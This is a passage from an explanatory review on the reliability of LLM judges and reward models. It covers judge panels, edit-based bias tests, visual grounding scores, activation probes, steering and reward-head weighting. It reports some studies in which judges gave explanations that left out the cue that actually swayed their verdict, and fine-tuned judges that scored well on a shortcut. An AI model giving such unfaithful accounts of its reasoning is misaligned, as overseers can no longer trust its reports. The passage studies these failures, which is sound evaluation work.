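In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A majority vote can also do worse than the best model when models answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

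Correlated judges can still form a useful panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online products, combined 21 judge setups that were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. A panel is also useful when there are no trusted labels to identify the best judge in advance.

If labels are available, developers can use them to choose different judges for different texts. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict when each of ten judges would agree with human experts, using features such as the text's length, complexity and topic. For each text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. It agreed with human ratings better than single judges or fixed juries did, and it worked best with about five to eight judges.

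Another option is to reject an answer even when only a few judges object. If each of three independent judges misses 30% of flaws, rejecting whenever any one objects reduces the misses to 2.7%. But if each also rejects 10% of sound answers, this rule rejects 27.1% of them, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote. The rule also doesn't help if the judges all miss the same flaws.

In the earlier study of programming feedback, any four of 14 judges could veto a comment. AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, reports that the largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 2.8% with this rule and 14.8% with a majority vote. An estimate can be this close even when many individual verdicts are wrong. At the veto's overall error rates, a batch of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones would have about 65 rejections, which is close to the right number. But about 42 of the rejected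 comments would be valid, and about 52 invalid ones would be accepted.

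## Can editing the answer or the evidence show which error a judge makes?

Combining several judges can reduce their errors, but it doesn't show what causes them. One way to look for the cause is to change a single feature of the answer or the evidence and ask the judge again. The verdict should change if the edit makes the answer better or worse, and stay the same otherwise.

### Edits that matter and edits that don't

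Tests for position, length and formatting bias use harmless edits, while tests that plant errors use edits that change quality. Each is easy to pass alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict is unmoved by every harmless edit, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit responds to every planted error. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore recommends running both on the same judge, which gives four combinations:

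| After a quality-changing edit | After a harmless edit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict moves | Verdict stays | The judge responds to something that the quality-changing edit altered |
| Verdict stays | Verdict stays | The judge missed the change or gave it too little weight |
| Verdict moves | Verdict moves | The judge may be reacting to any change at all |
| Verdict stays | Verdict moves | An irrelevant feature has undue influence, and the judge missed or underweighted the relevant one |

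Even the first combination doesn't prove the judge understood the flaw. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges often objected to outdated answers for the wrong reason and also flagged many matched correct answers.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. Making a sentence more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on accuracy, but it could affect one on tone. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while rewording the whole claim can leave its meaning unchanged.

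*A Judge Should Know What Changed* had LLM judges decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. A language model edited the claims, and three human annotators decided which edits had made a claim stronger or broader. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate, but the study could use only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. Nearly all the rejected ones were attempts to lengthen a sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. Padding is a common way to test for length bias, but it is evidently hard to do without altering the content.

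The seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the exaggerations. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after the most exaggerations, 56.1%. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier and 21.0% of those that deleted a hedge such as "may". As the paper acknowledges, a judge can notice a change and still return the same verdict if its scale is too coarse to reflect it, so these figures don't show that the judges failed to notice the other exaggerations.

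Other test suites combine both kinds of edit. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs rewrites that clearly violate a rubric with paraphrases and changes in format or length. Measuring the effect of a harmless edit also requires a baseline, because scores vary between runs on the same input. For judges that rate edited images, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) compared the effect of each irrelevant cue with the effects of a sham edit and of asking again. In 34 of 55 comparisons, the cue changed ratings of editing quality more than either baseline did.

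### Comparing an answer with itself

If a judge compares two unedited copies of the same answer, any preference between them is an error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls such preferences "dark current", after the current that flows through a light sensor in complete darkness.

In one test with 102 questions, two judges compared the better answer to each question with a copy of itself, and separately with a worse answer of similar length. Neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other, whether the prompt was neutral or strict, but a judge that called every comparison a tie would get the same result. The strict prompt also made both judges worse at picking the better answer. Qwen2.5-32B's success rate fell from 82.4% to 58.8%, and Qwen3.6-35B's from 87.3% to 79.4%. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 called 67 of its 204 comparisons between better and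 worse answers a tie, up from one with the neutral prompt.

Testing a judge on identical answers can also miss a position bias that appears when the wording differs. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, nonblank answers. On 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, each shown in both orders, it never declared a tie, and it chose the same position both times for 58 of them. Perhaps it recognized the duplicates and skipped the comparison. It also picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Pooling the blank and nonblank duplicates would therefore give it a false-preference rate of 67%, even though it made no such error on the nonblank pairs.

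Two answers that are computer programs can differ in wording but be provably equal. Usami and colleagues wrote pairs of such programs and checked that both gave the same results on every allowed input. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs. Two of the three also chose a correct program over a faulty one at least 95% of the time, so those two weren't just calling every pair a tie.

A judge that is told to pick a winner may be choosing between answers it sees as almost equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average gap of only 0.19 points out of 10 between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to two sets of answers. It still picked winners when it compared the answers directly, and on many questions with almost no gap, repeating the comparison often changed the winner.

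### When the verdict doesn't follow the edit

A verdict that doesn't change after an edit that alters the answer's quality is the hardest result to interpret. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, studied this result with judges that read an image along with a written solution. If the solution says the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is red, the researchers recolor the bar blue and leave the text alone. The claim is now true, so a judge that uses the image should change its verdict.

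Their verdict grounding score, $G$, is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share, $N$, that change when the researchers re-encode the image without altering its content. A judge scores 0 if it ignores the image and 1 if it changes its verdict after every such edit but never after a re-encoding.

A judge can get a low score because it ignores the image or because it uses the image but misses the edit. An edit can affect the verdict only if it changes what the judge takes the image to show, and a recolored bar may be hard to make out. Khanbayov and Kurban call the inability to tell these two cases apart by score the perceptibility confound.

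A detection test on the original image is meant to separate errors of perception from errors of weighing. The judge scores the correct solution and a copy with one false visual claim. The detection rate, $D$, is how often it scores the correct one higher. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image will succeed at most half the time, so a higher rate is evidence that it uses the image.

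The two tests together also give an estimate of how often the judge misses the edit. Let $r_0$ be the share of original images in which the judge's verdict relies on the right value, such as the bar's true color, and $r_1$ the same share for edited images. The judge passes the detection test when it reads the original correctly, so $D = r_0$. In the editing test, it first rejects the false claim, then accepts it if it reads the edited image correctly. The verdict therefore changes at a rate of $r_1$, and $G = r_1 - N$. Subtracting one from the other gives

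$$\underbrace{r_0 - r_1}_{\text{edit-miss rate}} = (D - G) - N.$$

LLaVA-OneVision, a small open judge, had an average detection rate of 0.64 and an average grounding score of 0.32 over four datasets. Re-encoding changed about 1% of its verdicts. Its edit-miss rate is therefore about 0.32 (0.31 from the rounded figures). This means its verdicts relied on the right value for 64% of the original images but only about 33% of the edited ones.

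| Judge | Detection | Grounding | Edit-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM 8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

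On the two larger datasets, judges acted on a median of about 54% of the edits they could otherwise read ($r_1/r_0$). An auditor who dismissed every judge with a grounding score below 0.20 would often be wrong. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge scored below 0.20 but still detected false claims more than half the time.

The most extreme case is Llama 3.2 Vision on 22 questions about the capital of a state highlighted on a map. It detected the false claim every time, but its grounding score was 0.00. Re-encoding changed none of its verdicts, so the formula gives an edit-miss rate of 100%. The edits did move its average raw score from 8.2 to 6.5, but this didn't show up in the yes-or-no verdicts because individual scores rarely crossed the cutoff. The drop is puzzling if these scores are for the solution that the edit made correct, because they should then have risen.

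### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a judge reads one visual attribute, compares it with the claim, and favors the solution if they match. It also requires the true and false versions of a solution to be equally convincing as text. Three of the four judges examined did not meet this requirement on one dataset, where they gave correct solutions ending in "yes" about 7 to 9 points out of 10 but correct solutions ending in "no" only about 3 to 5.

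Another assumption is that a judge never misreads the original image as showing the false value. When there are only two possible values, every misreading does this. A judge that misreads the original image this way accepts the false claim before the edit. If it then reads the edited image correctly, it accepts the claim again, and the formula counts the edit as missed even though the judge read it correctly.

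Two of the four datasets have this problem, including one of the two larger ones, so the table's averages are only rough guides. On the other large dataset, ChartQA, the published rates imply that judges acted on a median of about 60% of readable edits. LLaVA-OneVision's edit-miss rate there is 0.41.

Even if every assumption holds, the edit-miss rate doesn't separate perception errors from weighting errors. The "reading" in the formula is the value the verdict uses. That value stays the same if the judge fails to detect that the bar is now blue, or if it detects the new color but its expectations or the surrounding text override what it detected.

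Both explanations are plausible. When Khanbayov and Kurban made similar edits to ordinary photographs, human reviewers approved only 70 of 100, and in 16 of the 30 failures the new color wasn't visible enough. In support of the other explanation, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten image-reading models objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. The odd color registered about as strongly in the models' activations when the models answered "yellow" as when they answered "blue". These models were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge could override what it registers in the same way.

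### Asking about the feature and pointing it out

The obvious next step is to ask the judge about the edited feature. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare a correct answer with a copy that misdescribed the image. They also asked the judges directly about the image, and used the replies to sort the wrong verdicts:

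| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Also wrong when asked directly | Right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL 7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

More than half of the errors came from judges that could answer the question, but these were not necessarily all weighting errors. A direct question tells the judge where to look, and the judge may not have looked there when it compared the answers. Guessing also inflates the last column. If a judge errs only because it can't see the relevant detail, and the direct question has two possible answers, it will still guess right half the time. The test will wrongly classify those errors as cases in which it saw the detail.

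Evidence of a weighting error is stronger when the judge mentions the flaw without being asked. In two of the examples in *RealMath-Eval*, the judge named the student's key mistake in its explanation and still gave too high a score.

An evaluator can also point out the feature and have the judge grade again. In the example of judges M and P, this corrected P, which had missed the error, but not M, which had underweighted it. Pointing out a feature to a real judge can change what it attends to as well as the information it has.

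Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, measured how large that change can be. They let a model reason about an image, then swapped in a similar image with a different correct answer. When the model's own reasoning continued with a phrase such as "let me check the image again", the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered 34.1% of questions correctly. When a user told it to check again, its accuracy rose to 85.4%, close to the 88.8% it achieved when it saw only the new image. The user's instruction didn't say what had changed, and it raised the model's attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own phrase did.

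Directly doubling the attention to the image in a smaller version of the model raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. So the models could read the new image but often didn't use it without an intervention. Likewise, a judge that corrects its verdict after a reminder may have been able to perceive the feature but failed to do so the first time.

If the evaluator states that the answer contains an error, the judge may also accept that statement without checking it. To control for this, the evaluator can attach the same statement to the version without the error, where it is false. If the judge lowers both scores equally, it is probably following the statement. A neutral question, such as what color the tallest bar is, doesn't give away the answer but still directs the judge's attention to the bar. Asking about several features at once makes it less obvious which one matters.

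The clearest sign of a weighting error is a verdict that stays wrong after the judge has correctly described the answer's flaw. If reminding the judge of the flaw corrects the verdict, the judge may have either missed the flaw at first or weighed it badly.

### When the edit gives itself away

A judge can pass an editing test by detecting signs of the edit. In an early version of the map test, the false capital was almost never among the question's four options, so a judge could reject it without looking at the map. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed this by using only capitals that appeared among the options. To check whether judges were reacting to marks left by the image editor, they also used the same tool on an irrelevant part of the image and treated that as the harmless edit. This changed the grounding scores of eight judges by an average of only 0.025.

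Planted errors in text can leave much clearer signs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge reads a log of an AI agent's actions and has to find the step that caused the failure. In two of the agent systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95–100% of the planted errors using the reasoning from one step at a time, so it couldn't have checked steps against each other. GPT-4.1, which saw the whole log, found 58.8% of the errors in ALFAgent, one of these two systems.

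The ALFAgent logs had a second giveaway: in 310 of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was 99.7% accurate. Judges fine-tuned on these logs scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the stopping point but left the error in place. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The fine-tuned judges had apparently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

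Natural errors may not have such giveaways. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time each found 50.3% of the failures. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Their totals were equal because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural errors. Xu and Gao also scored GPT-4.1 on just the failures the classifier missed, and it found 56.8% of them. This is better evidence than its overall score that GPT-4.1 was checking the log.

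Ordinary preference benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length and punctuation. They matched 55–67% of the preferences on four public benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from doing well just by favoring long answers, but always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

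## Does a judge know more than its verdict says?

A verdict that stays the same after an edit doesn't show which error the judge made, so researchers also look for evidence in the judge's written reasons and its activations, though neither is a direct record of how it decided.

### Reasons that contradict the verdict

In the clinical experiment, misreported values were the hardest errors for the judges to catch, even with the full hospital record. Ghafouri read the explanations behind 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record and still passed the case.

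Those nine look like weighting errors, because the judge detected the contradiction but the verdict didn't reflect it. The other 31 explanations didn't mention a contradiction. That fits a perception error, but a judge may also detect a contradiction without mentioning it. The review was small and exploratory, and even if the 40 verdicts were a random sample, the true share of verdicts like those nine could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%.

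The order of the verdict and explanation also matters. A language model produces its output one token at a time, so an explanation that follows a verdict can't have influenced it. A judge that gives its verdict first may identify the contradiction only in its explanation.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Explanations can also omit something that did affect the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers and then gave a brief reason. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when labels dated it 2025 and the second 1950. Swapping the dates lowered this to 42%, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts depended on the dates.

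None of the reasons mentioned a date or a source, for either model or any label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the judges to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why the chosen answer was better. Still, someone who read only the reasons would have concluded that the labels had no effect.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested explanations more systematically. Five small open-weight judges compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning. The researchers changed only the labels attributing each summary to a language model or an older summarization program. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or an uninformative badge. In another condition, they judged with swapped labels and then saw the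 true ones.

The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama 3.1 8B's were in line with what the labels suggested, compared with at most about 10% for the other three judges. The size of the change is harder to trust. Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and reported average distances of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, for distances that large, the two explanations' embeddings would have to point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange when both explain the same verdict.

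They also tried two other procedures. One told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The other made the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, locked the notes, and let the judge score the summaries only from them. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text:

| Procedure | Verdicts revised after learning the true labels | Shift toward the padded summary, in points | Explanations in line with the padding |
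|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and brief explanation | 76–85% | 4–11 | 30–55% |
| Criteria in the prompt | 76–82% | 9–14 | 48–70% |
| Locked notes first | 5–22% | 0–2 | 15–26% |

Naming criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because it gave them more ways to justify preferring the longer text. The printed prompt for naming criteria asks for the verdict before the explanation, so it may not test reasoning before deciding. Locking the notes worked much better. Judges using locked notes declared ties on 82–94% of the unlabeled pairs, while judges using the ordinary prompt declared almost none, which may explain part of the improvement. Ties are the right verdict for equivalent paraphrases, but they also leave fewer preferences to sway. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

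Tapwal and colleagues treat stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. For example, a judge that gave every pair the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

A specific and correct description of a flaw is good evidence that the judge detected it, especially if the description came before the verdict, but it doesn't show how much the flaw affected the verdict. To find out, an evaluator has to change the flaw and see whether the verdict changes. If an explanation omits a feature, the judge may have missed it, ignored it or relied on it without saying so.

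### What a probe measures

With an open-weight model, researchers can look past its words. As the model reads, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. To train a probe, researchers record the activations $h$ for many items whose correct labels they know, often at the last token before the verdict. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

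$$P(\text{first answer is better}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. The judge itself doesn't change. If the probe then predicts the labels of new items, a simple weighted sum of the activations contains enough information to do so.

The 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested on deliberately misleading pairs, from the adversarial part of LLMBar, matched the human labels far less often than probes did. Two further comparisons, with length alone and with shuffled labels, help to interpret that gap:

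| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| The length of the answers alone | 0.80 |
| A probe on the activations | 0.846 |
| A probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The verdicts of 72% of the judges were less accurate than guessing, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 0.89 on easier LLMBar pairs. The probes were far more accurate, but length alone predicted the label almost as well, because the better answer in this set tends to be shorter. A probe could learn from the labels to favor shorter answers without detecting quality.

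Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 0.686, so the probe kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing. Shuffled labels gave 0.507, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores from random labels. On pairs balanced for length, a simpler probe reached 0.684, compared with 0.482 for the verdicts. The activations evidently contained information other than length, although it could include stylistic differences that the nine features don't capture.

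### Where probes add little

The advantage depended heavily on the benchmark. These are six of the eight that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
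| hh-rlhf | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

On JudgeBench's hard questions, the probe did no better than the verdict, and both were close to chance. On hh-rlhf, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, the probe did slightly worse than the verdict. Probes also did no better on two sets of answers in Indian languages, which judges scored one at a time against a rubric. Each of those sets had only 80 human scores, so the test could have missed a small gain.

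Across the eight benchmarks, the probe improved most on the judge's original verdict where length best predicted the label (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend probes for such benchmarks because surface features are likely to mislead the judge there. But a probe can also learn a shortcut most easily on those benchmarks, so the control they ran for surface features on LLMBar is more informative than the size of the gains.

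### What influences the verdict

Decoding the better answer from a judge's activations doesn't show that those activations influence the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested for influence by changing the activations of 41 judges during a run.

Copying in activations from a run on a different input could reverse a judge's verdict, starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network. Researchers could not read the verdict directly from the activations until about 91% of the way through. Disabling the few attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. These experiments show that the activations influence the verdict, but not that the judge used the information the probe decoded. The judges whose verdicts could be reversed earliest in the network were no more likely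 to benefit from a probe.

In one experiment, removing the direction in the activations that represented length eliminated the length bias but didn't improve agreement with human labels. If length had merely been overriding a sound assessment, agreement should have risen. The decodable information about which answer was better apparently had little influence on the verdict, even after the length bias was gone.

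Instructions didn't make the judges as accurate as a probe either. In a smaller comparison, six judges averaged 0.568 accuracy on four benchmarks. Telling them to ignore length and position raised this to 0.617, while a probe trained on 256 human labels reached 0.682. The judges may not have followed the instruction, or they may have had no other usable assessment to rely on.

### Adding and removing a bias

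In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a biased score without changing the text. They attached irrelevant cues to answers that judges scored from 1 to 10. For example, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points.

For cases in which a cue clearly changed the score, the researchers compared the activations with and without it. They summarized the difference as a direction $v$, then added a multiple of that direction to the activations at one layer:

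$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$, clean answers received scores like those the cue had produced. With a negative $\alpha$, answers carrying the cue returned to nearly their original scores. A random direction of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different cue had at most about half the effect of the matching direction. That was still several times the effect of a random direction, so the biases are partly shared.

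The result is evidence of a weighting error, since the trace of an irrelevant cue was enough to move the score. Subtracting that trace restored the earlier score, which suggests that the cue hadn't stopped the judge from assessing the rest of the answer. But the earlier score also came from the judge, so it may have been wrong. Xu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to give the largest shift that kept at least 93% of outputs valid and roughly preserved the ranking of answers, so the size of the shift doesn't measure the cue's ordinary influence. They conclude that the direction is enough to produce biased scores, not that judges normally become biased through it.

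### When training changes how a model reads what it represents

Laubrock compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock calculated their sensitivity, $d'$, from the probabilities they assigned to the two answers.

Probes had a median sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The sensitivity of the models' own answers was mostly near or below zero, and post-training lowered it by an average of 0.34. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but the effect depended on how the question was worded, and only eight comparisons showed a drop with all three wordings Laubrock tried.

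On the chat messages, where sensitivity was mostly negative, most post-trained models treated long words and low readability as signs of AI. On the whole, the text properties they relied on indicated the opposite of what the models took them to indicate. Giving the models 16 labeled examples often helped, which suggests that they went wrong partly because they misjudged which properties mattered.

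Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest $d'$ the test could measure was 4.54:

| Model | Probe, before → after | Answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 |

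Before post-training, Apertus and OLMo 2 answered badly even though a probe could separate every true statement from its false counterpart. Post-training fixed most or all of the problem. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 already answered perfectly before post-training, and OLMo 3 got somewhat worse after it.

To locate the changes, Laubrock copied activations between the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. In the authorship test, halfway through the network, copying the activations for the question that followed the text transferred the full difference between the versions, while copying those for the text had no effect. At that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text rather than how it represented it, although the representation did contribute in earlier layers of Apertus.

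For negation in OLMo 2, by contrast, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement to the original model. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement, but the probe did not detect this because it scored perfectly both before and after.

Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on different sets of training data. Training on 20,000 ordinary conversations gave a $d'$ of −0.30 on news articles. Adding 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of other news articles raised it to 4.28, while adding randomly labeled ones left it near zero. The correct labels also helped with textbook summaries but brought $d'$ on the chat messages to −0.58, because features typical of AI writing in news can be typical of human writing in chats. Results from probes on the texts themselves hardly changed, so the training mainly taught the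 model to use what it already represented in a new way, even where that was wrong.

### Summary scores and the activations behind them

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar question for judges that score news summaries. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers analyzed the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each set of activations into a few active features. They kept the 42–87 features that best separated good summaries from bad ones and trained probes on expert ratings.

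The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 other summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma probe | Qwen's score | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

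The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the gains for relevance were within the margin of error. The largest gains were for fluency, but part of that gap may come from how the judges used the rating scale. Alpha falls below zero if a judge consistently uses a different part of the scale than the experts do, whereas a probe trained on expert ratings learns to use the scale as they do. These judges had reason to rate differently, because the instructions asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase.

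Haldar and colleagues checked for this by fitting a second probe to the judge's output, using the same expert ratings. Agreement improved but stayed lower than with the probe on the activations. Simple statistics of the text, such as surface style, reached an alpha of at most 0.14 for fluency, so they don't explain the result either. Summaries of the same article, or by the same summarization system, could appear in both the training and test sets, which might have helped the probes. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

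### What a successful probe leaves open

Laubrock's authorship results show how easily a probe can compute something that the judge never did. A classifier that used only word frequencies, without any language model, reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chat messages, above the typical probe's 1.35, so the words alone contained clues to authorship. A successful probe therefore shows that the model's activations contain such clues, but doesn't show that the model inferred who wrote the message.

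The negated statements are a subtler example. Each one says that a city is *not* in some country, so it is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe could score perfectly by detecting whether they match and reversing the answer, even if the model represented the match and the word "not" without ever combining them.

Another of Laubrock's tests supports this explanation. A probe trained on ordinary statements got the negated ones backward in the original versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe got them right, at 0.69 and 3.05. So the original models' general representation of truth seems to have ignored the negation. Whether they "perceived" that a negated statement was true depends on which probe one relies on, since the probe with the perfect score suggests that they did.

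A probe that has found the judge's general sense of quality should also work on other benchmarks, so testing it on different material is a useful control. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did not work on other benchmarks without new labels. Laubrock's newspaper probe got the chat messages backward in both Gemma models, with a median $d'$ of −0.46.

Among the other controls, shuffling the labels tests whether the training procedure alone produces high scores, and removing surface features tests for shortcuts. A classifier given only the text tests whether the judge's processing adds anything. Giving the same labels to a method that uses only the judge's output tests whether the labels explain the probe's gain. Changing the decoded feature and comparing the effect with that of random changes tests whether the feature can influence the verdict. A probe that passed all the controls would be good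 evidence that the judge registered a feature and gave it too little weight. None of these studies reports the full set for a single judge and flaw.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the judge lacks the information, either. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, a simpler probe that used a reduced version of the activations reached 0.758, while the fuller one reached 0.846 on the same judges. The simpler probe alone would have led us to underestimate how much information the activations contained. A probe can also fail because it has too few labels, uses the wrong layer or token, or can't recover the information with a weighted sum. Haldar and colleagues recorded only the last token before the score, so they could have missed information that was in the activations while the judge processed the article but was gone by that token.

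The probes' near-chance results on JudgeBench fit the evidence that judges often can't grade problems they can't solve, but they don't prove that the judges had no relevant information. Outsiders can't run this test on judges such as GPT-4o, which they can use only through a company's service.

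## How do the two errors get into trained reward models?

Probes and edited answers help researchers find errors in a finished grader. With a reward model, researchers can also trace errors back to the pairs of answers that trained it. A typical reward model has two parts. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer, the reward head, turns those numbers into a score:

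$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Roughly, a reward model makes a perception error when the network never computes a feature, so the feature is missing from $h$, and a weighting error when the feature is in $h$ but $w$ gives it too much or too little weight.

### When the better answer is always longer

Suppose the only features that matter are correctness, with weight $w_c$, and length, with weight $w_l$. In every training pair, the preferred answer is correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the preferred one is longer by exactly one unit. The preferred answer then always leads by $w_c + w_l$, so the Bradley-Terry loss for every pair is

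$$-\log \sigma(w_c + w_l).$$

Weights of 4 and 0 give the same loss as 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. The data fix only the sum. Standard training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so weights that start equal stay equal. If training stops when the sum reaches 4, each weight is 2. If the network doesn't compute correctness at all, length gets the full 4. The table shows the correct answer's lead on new pairs:

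| The correct answer is | Network registers both features | Network registers only length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 4 | 4 |
| The same length | 2 | 0 |
| Shorter | 0 | −4 |

Both models judge pairs like those in training perfectly. When the correct answer is shorter, the first model, which has a weighting error, can only score the two answers equally, while the second confidently picks the wrong one. Pairs of equal length also distinguish the two models.

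Real features rarely move together this perfectly, but strong correlation causes a milder form of the problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers two desirable features, such as truthfulness and following instructions, whose values are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. Only pairs in which each answer is better on one feature reveal how much each feature counts, and their share is

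$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

With no correlation, half of the pairs are informative. At a correlation of 0.9, only 14% are, so a few mislabeled pairs can shift the weights considerably.

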